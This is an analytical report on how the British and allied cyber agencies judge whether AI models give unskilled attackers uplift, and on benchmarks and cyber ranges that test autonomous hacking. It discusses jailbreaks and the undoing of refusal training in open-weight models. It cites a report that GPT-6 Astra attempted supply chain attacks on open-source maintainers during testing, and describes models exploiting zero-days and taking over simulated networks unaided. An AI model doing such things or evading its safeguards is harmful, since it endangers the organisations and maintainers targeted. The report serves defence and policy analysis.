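# How governments assess and respond to the risk that AI lets unskilled people carry out serious cyberattacks

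## The question agencies are asking, and the terms they use

Breaking into a company's network has usually taken training, or the money to hire someone who has it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write code, explain error messages and, with suitable software, carry out a long series of steps on their own. Intelligence and security agencies in several countries are therefore trying to find out whether someone who could not have broken into such a network last year can now do so with a model's help.

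Agencies have in mind a low-skilled actor, meaning a person or group that could not plan and carry out a serious intrusion without ready-made tools or outside help. Researchers use the term uplift for the difference between what such an actor can do with a model and what the same actor can do with the other tools available. Suppose a teenager breaks into a shop's website by following a chatbot's instructions, but could have done it with a free scanning program and an online tutorial. The uplift is close to zero, apart from any time saved, even though the chatbot helped at every step. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though less capable models can also help a beginner.

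### Who is asking

The bodies working on the question have quite different jobs.

- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, judges cyber threats to the UK and advises organisations on defence.
- The AI Security Institute, also British, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, hacking among them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence for the United States and helps protect its most sensitive government systems.
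- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American civilian agencies and operators of essential services defend their networks.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime in the United States and issues warnings based on its cases.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and works with the companies that build them.
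- The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose cyber agencies often publish warnings together.

Outsiders can check some of this work more easily than the rest. NCSC analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources, according to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a November 2026 assessment that looks ahead to 2028. Readers outside government see the judgements but only part of the evidence and reasoning behind them. In *Hacking with AI*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) largely agreed with an earlier NCSC assessment but noted that its public version did not set out the reasoning in detail.

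Some American documents are harder to follow because they use a new term for AI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice dated 5 December, uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where other agencies write AI. Developers normally use that word for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people at almost everything, but the FBI uses it to mean AI in general. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term, and the order gives it the legal definition that AI already had. Departments have followed the order unevenly, and some federal web pages use both terms.

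### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow roughly the same course, although specialists divide it into different stages. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide for businesses, names four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Hamin and Scott use five, condensed from the fourteen steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attacker finds a target, gets in, gains control of more of the network, and then steals or disrupts something. A careful attacker also tries to avoid notice throughout.

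Finding a target has never taken much skill. Attackers collect staff names from social media and run off-the-shelf scanning tools to see which programs a company exposes to the internet. Many send the same email to thousands of people, or scan large parts of the internet, and attack whoever falls for the email or whichever weak systems they find, rather than choosing a victim in advance.

Breaking into a system can be trivial or extremely hard, depending on the route. An attacker may guess a weak password or trick an employee into revealing one. The other main route is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method for using it. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) distinguishes in its glossary between vulnerabilities that have a security fix and "zero-days", which have none. If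 a fix exists, the attacker needs only a ready-made exploit and a victim who has not installed the update. Obtaining a zero-day takes real expertise or a lot of money. The NCSC wrote in 2016 that such flaws sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Beginners tended to get stuck at the next stage. The first foothold is often one employee's account or a single machine, with little of value on it. The attacker then has to obtain wider permissions (privilege escalation) and move to other systems (lateral movement), ideally ending up with an administrator's account. Networks are laid out differently, so the attacker must make sense of unfamiliar systems and decide what to try next without setting off an alarm. Downloaded tools help less with this than with scanning. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC expected lateral movement, vulnerability research and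 the writing of exploits and malicious software to keep relying on human expertise in the near term.

In the last stage, the attacker copies files out, redirects payments, deletes systems, or encrypts the victim's data and demands a ransom. This may be technically easy for someone who already has administrator access. Leaving without a trace is harder, and the NCSC associated it with the more capable attackers, while some others want to be as noticeable as possible.

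So expertise used to matter most in finding new vulnerabilities and in the middle of the intrusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary on misuse data from the AI company Anthropic, describes the skill needed for a complete attack as a filter that kept out most would-be attackers, and argues that the filter is weakening. Its evidence is second-hand and covers only people who use Anthropic's models, but the change it describes is exactly what agencies fear.

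### Kinds of attacker, and why novices matter separately

In its January 2024 assessment the NCSC sorted attackers into three tiers, by intent, skill and resources.

| Attackers | Intent | Skill and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | High | Great skill in both AI and hacking; ample resources |
| Other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, organised crime groups | High | Skilled at hacking; some limits on resources |
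| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Opportunistic | Novice skills; few resources |

Hacktivists attack computer systems for political or ideological reasons. The table splits hacking for hire into two tiers because a firm that supplies governments has little in common with a freelancer who breaks into email accounts for a fee. "Novice" describes a level of skill, and a novice may be a criminal, a hacktivist or a freelancer. The table leaves out insiders, such as resentful employees, who already have valid accounts and don't need to break in.

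Less skilled attackers have long used tools built by more skilled ones. The NCSC's 2016 guide distinguished bespoke tools, which people with specialist knowledge build for a particular purpose, from commodity tools, which anyone can find online and operate fairly easily. Once defenders discover a bespoke tool in use, it usually becomes a commodity, sometimes within days. Criminals also sell their tools as a service, and in 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to do the same with AI. Beginners therefore had plenty of help before language models existed, and any estimate of uplift has to use that help as its baseline.

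Hamin and Scott separated two ways in which AI might make matters worse. It might make skilled attackers better, which is chiefly a problem of espionage and conflict between states, or it might increase the number of people who can attack at all. In the second case, they doubted that organisations would cope well with a surge of attacks, even fairly crude ones. Intruders already break into many organisations every year, and Hamin and Scott saw little sign that they are running out of weaknesses to exploit. If they are right, cybercrime is limited more by the number of attackers and the hours they work than by the number of weaknesses, and more attackers would mean more victims. Nobody has measured this directly, but British officials now reason along similar lines. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne,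 who warned that attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate.

Low-skilled actors are also hard to deter. A government can threaten another with sanctions or retaliation, and state hackers answer to superiors who must weigh those consequences, but scattered beginners have no leadership to threaten. Police must identify them one at a time, often in other countries. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced two indictments over attacks by pro-Russian hacktivists on critical infrastructure. Both named the same woman, a Ukrainian national arrested and extradited earlier that year, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

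Those hacktivists are also an example of the recklessness. In a joint warning from December 2025, *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, the FBI, CISA, NSA and their partners reported that they had seen the groups "willfully cause actual harm" to vulnerable infrastructure, though they judged the groups' attacks less sophisticated and lower in impact than those of state hackers. Unlike a spy inside a water company's network, who generally wants to stay unnoticed, a hacktivist may simply want to break something.

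A novice with AI help is still less dangerous than a state. The NCSC has twice described the help that AI gives novices as uplift "from a low base", and even a novice who improves greatly may still fail against a well-defended network. The concern is how many such attackers there might be and how little restraint they show.

### What models can do and what attackers are doing

Public debate about AI and hacking tends to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model can do a hacking task, that a low-skilled person can get the model to do it, and that low-skilled people are using models this way.

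Testing can show that a model is able to do a task, but not what a beginner could achieve with it at home. Specialists usually set up the tests, often with a level of access to the model that the public lacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. British officials think progress of this sort changes the risk for every organisation, and they called for action in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post of 1 December 2026.

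That depends partly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor users and turn them away. Safeguards are the measures providers take to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, monitoring use, and checking accounts. A jailbreak is a way to get the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training, and no provider sees what they ask. A beginner who doesn't know how to undo it can use a version that someone else has altered and shared. Some people also resell access to hosted models illegally. Martin reports that the NCSC named such resellers,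 together with cheap and capable open models, among the reasons attacks now cost less.

Hamin and Scott pointed out that the code or email a hacker wants closely resembles what an honest user wants, so a filter strict enough to stop the hacker will also obstruct legitimate work. Better engineering of safeguards may not remove this difficulty.

Access to a model is only part of the risk, because the user must also be able to use its answers. In June 2023 Hamin and Scott had people with varying technical experience attempt hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online material. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but it also made things up, which novices were poorly equipped to notice. Its safeguards made it less useful to people who wanted general instruction on how to proceed, though even they found ways around them. The models in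 that experiment are long out of date, and so is Hamin and Scott's remark that there was no evidence yet of a model completing several phases of an attack unaided. Attackers can now use agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a language model plan and run the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. Users have less need to judge whether a command is correct if the software runs it, reads the error and tries again.

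Only investigation of real incidents can show that low-skilled actors are doing this, and that evidence is hard to interpret. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and the FBI has described campaigns since at least October that used frameworks such as ARTEX. Investigators recognise this activity by its quick decisions, its rapid reworking of failed requests and its use of newly discovered passwords. They can use these signs to tell software from a human at a keyboard, but can learn very little from them about whether the person who started the software was an expert or a beginner. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX.

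After describing what Mythos could do, CSIS called fears of autonomous attacks understandable but misplaced, arguing that the urgent problem is that AI speeds up methods attackers already use. This argument is about what attackers are doing and doesn't contradict the test results. A shortage of known cases also wouldn't prove that beginners are incapable of serious attacks. Criminals who make a living from stolen passwords may see no reason to change, and many victims never learn who attacked them or with what.

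In November 2026 the NCSC said that the frameworks gave attackers no capability that the typical attacker could not already get, but also that they contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true for an attacker of ordinary skill, since the methods are old and the gain is in speed, thoroughness and low cost. A low-skilled actor could gain more, because a tool that has been free to download for years may still have been useless to someone who did not know how to operate it.

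## What intelligence agencies have judged about low-skilled attackers

The NCSC has published three formal assessments of how AI will change hacking, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Each covers roughly the following two years and includes what British analysts expected low-skilled actors to gain. Enough time has passed to compare the earlier forecasts with events.

### How an assessment is made

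The NCSC's assessment team works to the standards that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a British government office, sets for intelligence analysts. The team uses secret and open sources and asks government, industry and foreign partners for expert input. Its documents begin with the main conclusions, called key judgements, followed by the scope, assumptions and reasoning. The public text may begin as a secret one. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the May 2025 assessment, told a conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor.

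The team words every judgement and prediction using the probability yardstick, which assigns a probability range to each of seven phrases. The examples below come from the NCSC's work on AI.

| Phrase | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 (May 2025) |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None in the 2024 or 2025 assessment |
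| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (May 2025) |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences do not keep up (May 2025) |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | "Technical surprise" in AI and hacking (May 2025) |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (November 2026) |
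| Almost certain | 95% or more | Capable criminal groups sell AI-enabled hacking tools (January 2024) |

There are gaps between the probability bands, so an analyst who thinks the odds are exactly even has to choose the band above or below. "Realistic possibility" means only slightly worse than even odds, but is easy to misread as an outside chance.

*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that they can demand payment, against critical national infrastructure by 2028. "Highly likely" means an 80–90% chance, so if the NCSC is well calibrated, one or two of every ten events it rates this way will not happen. The May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" to 2027 means a 25–35% chance. A company that took this to mean it didn't need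 to plan for such attacks yet was ignoring a risk of at least one in four.

Journalists tend to drop or change the agencies' probability terms when they report these judgements. The headline of ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) presents the November forecast as a certainty, although the summary line beneath it uses "likely". Tech Monitor wrote that AI tools "will likely" help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027, but the NCSC had written "almost certainly". Most people learn of these judgements through the press, so they may never see the probability that the analysts chose.

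### The January 2024 assessment

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help novices mainly at the start of an attack. It wrote that AI makes it easier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists to gain access and gather information. Its most detailed judgement is a table of how much it expected AI to help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack over two years.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novices |
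|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and studying a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Tricking people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

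The NCSC ranks the sizes, from smallest to largest, as minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant. The largest gain in the table goes to novices, for tricking people. A chatbot can write a convincing message without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give phishing away. But novices gain nothing once they have to move through a network. The analysts therefore expected novices to break into more accounts and devices, but mostly to get stuck at the same point as before. They still thought this would probably add to ransomware worldwide, because ransomware gangs need a way in and often get one through phishing.

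The row on malware and exploits gives novices a moderate gain, which seems to conflict with the NCSC's statement elsewhere in the document that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. The explanation may be that novices would get their tools from someone else. The NCSC expected the middle tier to pass AI-enabled tools down to novices, and it was almost certain that capable groups would sell them to anyone willing to pay. On that reading, the table counts the tools beginners can buy as well as what they can learn from a model. Bought tools are not a new kind of help, since criminals were renting them out long before chatbots.

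The NCSC thought training data was the main constraint on skilled attackers' use of AI. A model could learn to produce malware that evades security filters only if it were trained on good examples, and the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had large enough collections. It judged the more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. The table lists a "realistic possibility of uplift" for these states, which is a probability, while its other cells give the size of the uplift. It therefore doesn't show whether the NCSC expected states to gain more from AI-made tools than novices would.

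These forecasts assumed no significant breakthrough towards AI that transforms society. The NCSC said such a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malware and zero-day exploits. It also saw a realistic possibility that expertise, money and data would matter less as better models spread.

### The May 2025 assessment

Sixteen months later, the NCSC had shifted its attention from phishing to software flaws. It judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It was almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, meaning those that already have a fix. The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further.

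This matters for novices because known flaws are the ones they might be able to exploit. The NCSC judged that the larger gains, in finding zero-days, would go to skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own. It expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models.

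It was also more specific about how help would reach beginners. It said skilled criminals were highly likely to work on getting around the safeguards of AI models and of commercial penetration-testing tools, which security professionals use to attack a client's systems with permission, and then offer the results as a service. This would improve novices' ability, again from a low base, to carry out opportunistic information gathering and "disruptive operations". The 2024 passage on novices had covered gaining access and collecting information, so the NCSC now thought AI might help beginners cause disruption too.

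But it still didn't expect AI to replace an expert in a difficult intrusion. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027, and said skilled attackers would have to stay involved and would experiment with automating parts of the work.

None of the NCSC's six key judgements mentions novices. The closest is that the spread of AI tools will highly likely give a wider range of state and non-state actors the means to break into systems. In another, the NCSC foresees a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that fall behind. Novices would presumably find most of their victims among those that fall behind, though the NCSC did not say so.

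### The Five Eyes alert of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance issued an alert in far more urgent language than the NCSC had used a year earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the alliance warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and said "The timeline is not years, it is months". That statement is harder to assess than the NCSC's forecasts because it contains neither a probability nor a definite event. It might come true when a model first runs a whole intrusion, when criminals start using such models, or when their victims' losses rise, and these could be a year or more apart.

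A joint alert may also look better supported than it is. The five countries share intelligence, so their agencies will have relied partly on the same reports, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if five separate investigations had reached the same conclusion.

Officials cite the number of flaws that software makers are now finding as evidence that the change has begun. The NCSC's Richard Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The British government has also tried the technology on its own networks. It planned Project DROMOS as a four-week trial, then extended it to live systems and found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical.

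All this is good evidence that AI finds flaws quickly when professionals use it, but it bears only indirectly on low-skilled actors. Each published fix reveals a flaw that they could never have found themselves, so many more fixes could give them more ways to attack, provided that a skilled person or a model supplies the exploit. As of 3 November, however, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

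In its public guidance page *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, NCSC New Zealand makes much the same argument as British officials. It expects "malicious actors" to exploit newly found vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than before, but that phrase covers both military hacking units and teenagers. The American warnings about pro-Russian hacktivists and about ARTEX were more specific about the attackers, but they described campaigns already under way and did not forecast how many novices will become attackers because of AI.

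### The judgements of autumn 2026

The NCSC's latest judgements run to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review published on 3 November, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It expects these increases in activities including ransomware, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. Constantin reports that the NCSC was almost certain that AI would act as a "force multiplier".

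The forecasts about states are more definite. The NCSC judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and said that China highly likely has the intent to do so.

Horne had already given a forecast about infrastructure in June, in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expected that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology, at scale, across critical infrastructure. The June forecast required widespread exploitation, while a single ransomware attack could fulfil the November one, so the change from "likely" in June to "highly likely" in November is not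 evidence of growing confidence.

Published assessments now focus less on what each kind of attacker gains than they did in 2024, and more on what might happen to essential services. This makes it harder to tell how much of the threat comes from novices, because either an experienced gang or a beginner who rented everything needed could carry out the predicted ransomware attack. Horne's figures suggest that states are currently the larger problem for infrastructure. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed that about 75% had links to states, leaving roughly a quarter for everyone else, including organised criminals.

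The June forecast about known flaws may be more relevant to novices than the November forecast about ransomware. Essential services often run on old equipment that is hard to update, and a known flaw may already have a public exploit. If AI can find the exposed systems and apply the exploit, the person directing it needs far less skill than the NCSC assumed in 2024.

### How the forecasts have turned out

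Some of the NCSC's forecasts have been accurate. In both 2024 and 2025 it expected AI to improve existing methods, and in 2025 it said this was more likely than new kinds of threat. According to HSToday, the NCSC's 2025 annual review found that AI was improving existing methods rather than creating new kinds of threat. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through public-facing applications, phishing, misused valid accounts or remote services, all of which are familiar routes. Martin reported that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described on 24 November also exploited no new kinds of weakness. The forecast was fairly safe, since attackers have little reason to invent methods while the old ones work, but many people were predicting more unusual threats.

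The best-known forecast of 2024, the NCSC's judgement that AI would almost certainly raise the volume and impact of attacks within two years, is much harder to check. The NCSC (2024) confirmed its own forecast in almost the same words later that year, when it wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks".

The incident counts don't settle the question either. The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* reports 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. The NCSC counted 80 in the year to August 2026, a drop of about three-fifths while models were improving quickly. In 2024 the NCSC had written that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. By that test, attackers harnessed AI effectively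 in 2025 but not in 2026, which is hard to believe.

A better explanation is that the count includes only incidents that could disrupt critical services, expose sensitive data or affect a large part of the public or the economy. In the latest year, only 80 of the 1,831 reports that reached the NCSC's incident team qualified. A few capable groups can raise or lower the count, but it could stay the same despite thousands of crude attacks on small firms. Even if AI had doubled the number of successful novices, the count might well not have risen.

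The NCSC was partly right about how help would reach beginners. In 2025 it predicted that attackers would repurpose AI-enabled penetration-testing tools, and the frameworks in use by late 2026 did come from authorised security testing. It also expected skilled criminals to act as middlemen. Illegal resellers of model access do this to some extent, but the frameworks and cheap open models are so widely available that a beginner may not need a criminal supplier.

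The forecasts of technical capability look too cautious. In 2025 the NCSC linked AI-assisted discovery of zero-days to skilled attackers who could adapt or build their own models. Less than a year later a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Mythos, was finding zero-days unaided. The forecast was about attackers, and Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so Mythos doesn't strictly refute it. But the expertise to build a specialised system, which the NCSC had treated as the scarce resource, mattered less than expected.

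The NCSC also judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027. Since then, models have taken over simulated networks unaided in the AI Security Institute's tests, and real attackers use agentic offensive frameworks. Whether this contradicts the forecast depends mostly on what counts as "advanced". The simulated networks had no real victims, and the real attacks have relied on old weaknesses. Reasonable people could disagree, and clearer cases could still appear before the forecast period ends.

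The NCSC's account of what attackers were doing changed within three weeks. At the launch of the annual review on 3 November, officials warned of a coming surge, although no matching rise in exploitation had appeared. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. If that report is right, the rise had already begun when officials spoke on 3 November.

The two statements don't quite contradict each other. One compared exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws, and the other concerned AI-assisted attacks, which can increase even if the total number of attacks doesn't. The annual review's statistics also stop at 31 August. But the episode shows that even an agency that receives reports from across the country may be slow to see a pattern. The Five Eyes' timing looks fairly good, with about two to three months between their alert and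 the start of the rise, if this is the kind of rise they meant.

### How far to trust this kind of judgement

Secrecy makes these judgements hard for outsiders to assess. When the NCSC judges that China highly likely intends to use AI against critical infrastructure, it may have an intercepted order or a chain of inferences from open reporting, and outsiders can't tell which. The yardstick shows how probable the analysts think something is, but not how good their evidence is. A probability of 85% can come from one excellent source or a dozen poor ones. Secrecy may matter less for judgements about novices, since much of what they use is on public websites, where academics and security companies can examine it themselves.

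Loose wording is a bigger problem, because the yardstick puts numbers on the probability of an event, but the event itself is often undefined. The claim that AI raised the volume of attacks would be true even if the increase were only 1%, and "significant uplift" has no unit. Four of the six key judgements of May 2025 use only "almost certainly" to express likelihood. These judgements predict, for example, that attacks will become more effective or that AI will give attackers more targets. Analysts can be almost certain of such broad claims because they are nearly impossible to get wrong.

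This also makes the forecasts hard to score properly. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30%, the automation forecast will score 0.49 if such attacks occur by the end of 2027 and 0.09 if they don't. Neither score would be informative alone, because about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. Scoring becomes informative over dozens of forecasts with clear outcomes, but few of the NCSC's dozens of public forecasts on AI have them. One that does concerns the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation, which researchers could measure. The NCSC could have chosen a similarly measurable outcome for novices, such as the number of convicted intruders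 with no technical background.

Agencies also have reasons to warn early. People will remember an attack that nobody predicted far longer than a warning that came to nothing. Warnings can help justify spending, too. In the annual review that carried the forecasts to 2028, the NCSC described a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. These incentives don't make the forecasts wrong, but they probably bias them somewhat towards alarm.

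The record shows less alarmism than one might expect. The NCSC judged in 2024 that AI would give novices "no uplift" at the hardest stage, and in 2025 it called full automation unlikely. Its known errors about what models could do were mostly underestimates. In early November 2026, it did not claim that exploitation had risen, although a rise would have strengthened its case. Horne has also repeatedly said that neglected basic security is the underlying problem, which would be an odd message if the agency were trying to stoke fear of AI. The joint Five Eyes alert is most open to the charge of alarmism because it contains so little that readers can test.

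There is a good case for making such judgements anyway. An organisation can take years to replace old equipment, and by the time incident data showed a marked rise, in November 2026, the attacks had been under way for two months. A company that had acted on the NCSC's warning about known vulnerabilities eighteen months earlier would have been much better placed. It could otherwise have relied only on tests, which in 2025 measured models and not the people using them, or on the few published cases. When analysts combine several kinds of weak evidence and put a probability on their conclusion, others can at least challenge it. The NCSC's 2024 table is the best example. Its units are vague, but it gives a separate judgement for each stage of an attack, so a critic can question whether "no uplift" in lateral movement still holds.

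How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what a government uses it for. The NCSC mostly uses its judgements to urge organisations to install updates and protect accounts, which would be worth doing even if AI gave novices no help, so an error in the probability does little harm. An error matters more when a government is deciding whether to withhold a capable model from most of its potential users, because that also deprives people who would have used the model to find and fix flaws. "Uplift from a low base" is weak grounds for that decision, because a government would want to know how large the uplift is.

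## Tests of what models can do without human help

In 2024 the NCSC expected that AI would not help novices move through a network. Researchers can test this kind of expectation by giving a model a goal, a computer with hacking tools and a budget, and recording how far it gets without human help.

Agencies care whether a model can run a whole intrusion by itself because the user's skill would then matter much less. These tests can't measure uplift, since no novice takes part, but a success shows that the model needed no hacking skill from a person once the test began. A failure is harder to interpret, because a person might have helped the model past the one step where it got stuck.

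### Hacking puzzles

The narrowest tests are puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. The designer hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to read the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

Models have progressed through these levels quickly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a post from April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's newly announced Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

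Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't. But they make hacking look easier than it is, because every puzzle has a solution, while someone attacking a real company may spend a week on a system with no usable flaw. Each puzzle also tests only a few skills in isolation, and AISI points out that a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines.

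### Flaws in real software

Other tests use real-world software. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit for it, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Most public benchmarks test the second step by giving the model a known flaw and requiring a working exploit.

The benchmarks differ a lot in what counts as success. CyberGym covers 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and the model only has to crash the program. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from websites, and gives full marks only if the model can make the browser run code the model has chosen. ExploitGym requires the same result on 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, but with the standard protections turned off.

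GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from the autumn of 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A company commentary on the launch, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the model's lower scores of 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

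The 39% figure is probably the most relevant of these to low-skilled attackers, who depend on known flaws that victims haven't fixed yet. A model's training data may also include published explanations of older flaws. A model that can build a working exploit for two in five recent browser flaws would still greatly help someone who could build none.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws can lead to the required result. If OpenAI used the standard setup, the 42.4% score is around two-thirds of the practical maximum.

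The designers gave that estimate to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, for its review of the public evidence on Mythos, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

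Sceptics had argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found that the evidence they were using gave this some support. Some of the early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so they could show little difference between the two.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a major advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations that used the model to secure their own software recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers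 had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos was mainly better at judging which ones were real and serious, partly because it could build an exploit to check. This saves a professional time, but it could matter more to a beginner, who has no other way of telling whether a flaw is real.

Progress continued after the review. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for this kind of work, solved 34 (15%).

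### Cyber ranges

The broadest tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network with several machines, user accounts and security settings. The tester gives the model a starting point and a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. The model has to explore the network, choose a route to the goal, and use each successful step to make the next one possible.

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

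Small differences in how reliably models complete each step can make a large difference to how often they finish a long attack. If every step is equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt, a model that gets 90% of steps right would finish about 3% (0.9³²) of its attempts at a 32-step attack. A model that gets 98% right would finish about half. In real runs, a model can go back and try something else after a failure, but the calculation helps explain why one model may almost never finish a range while its successor finishes regularly.

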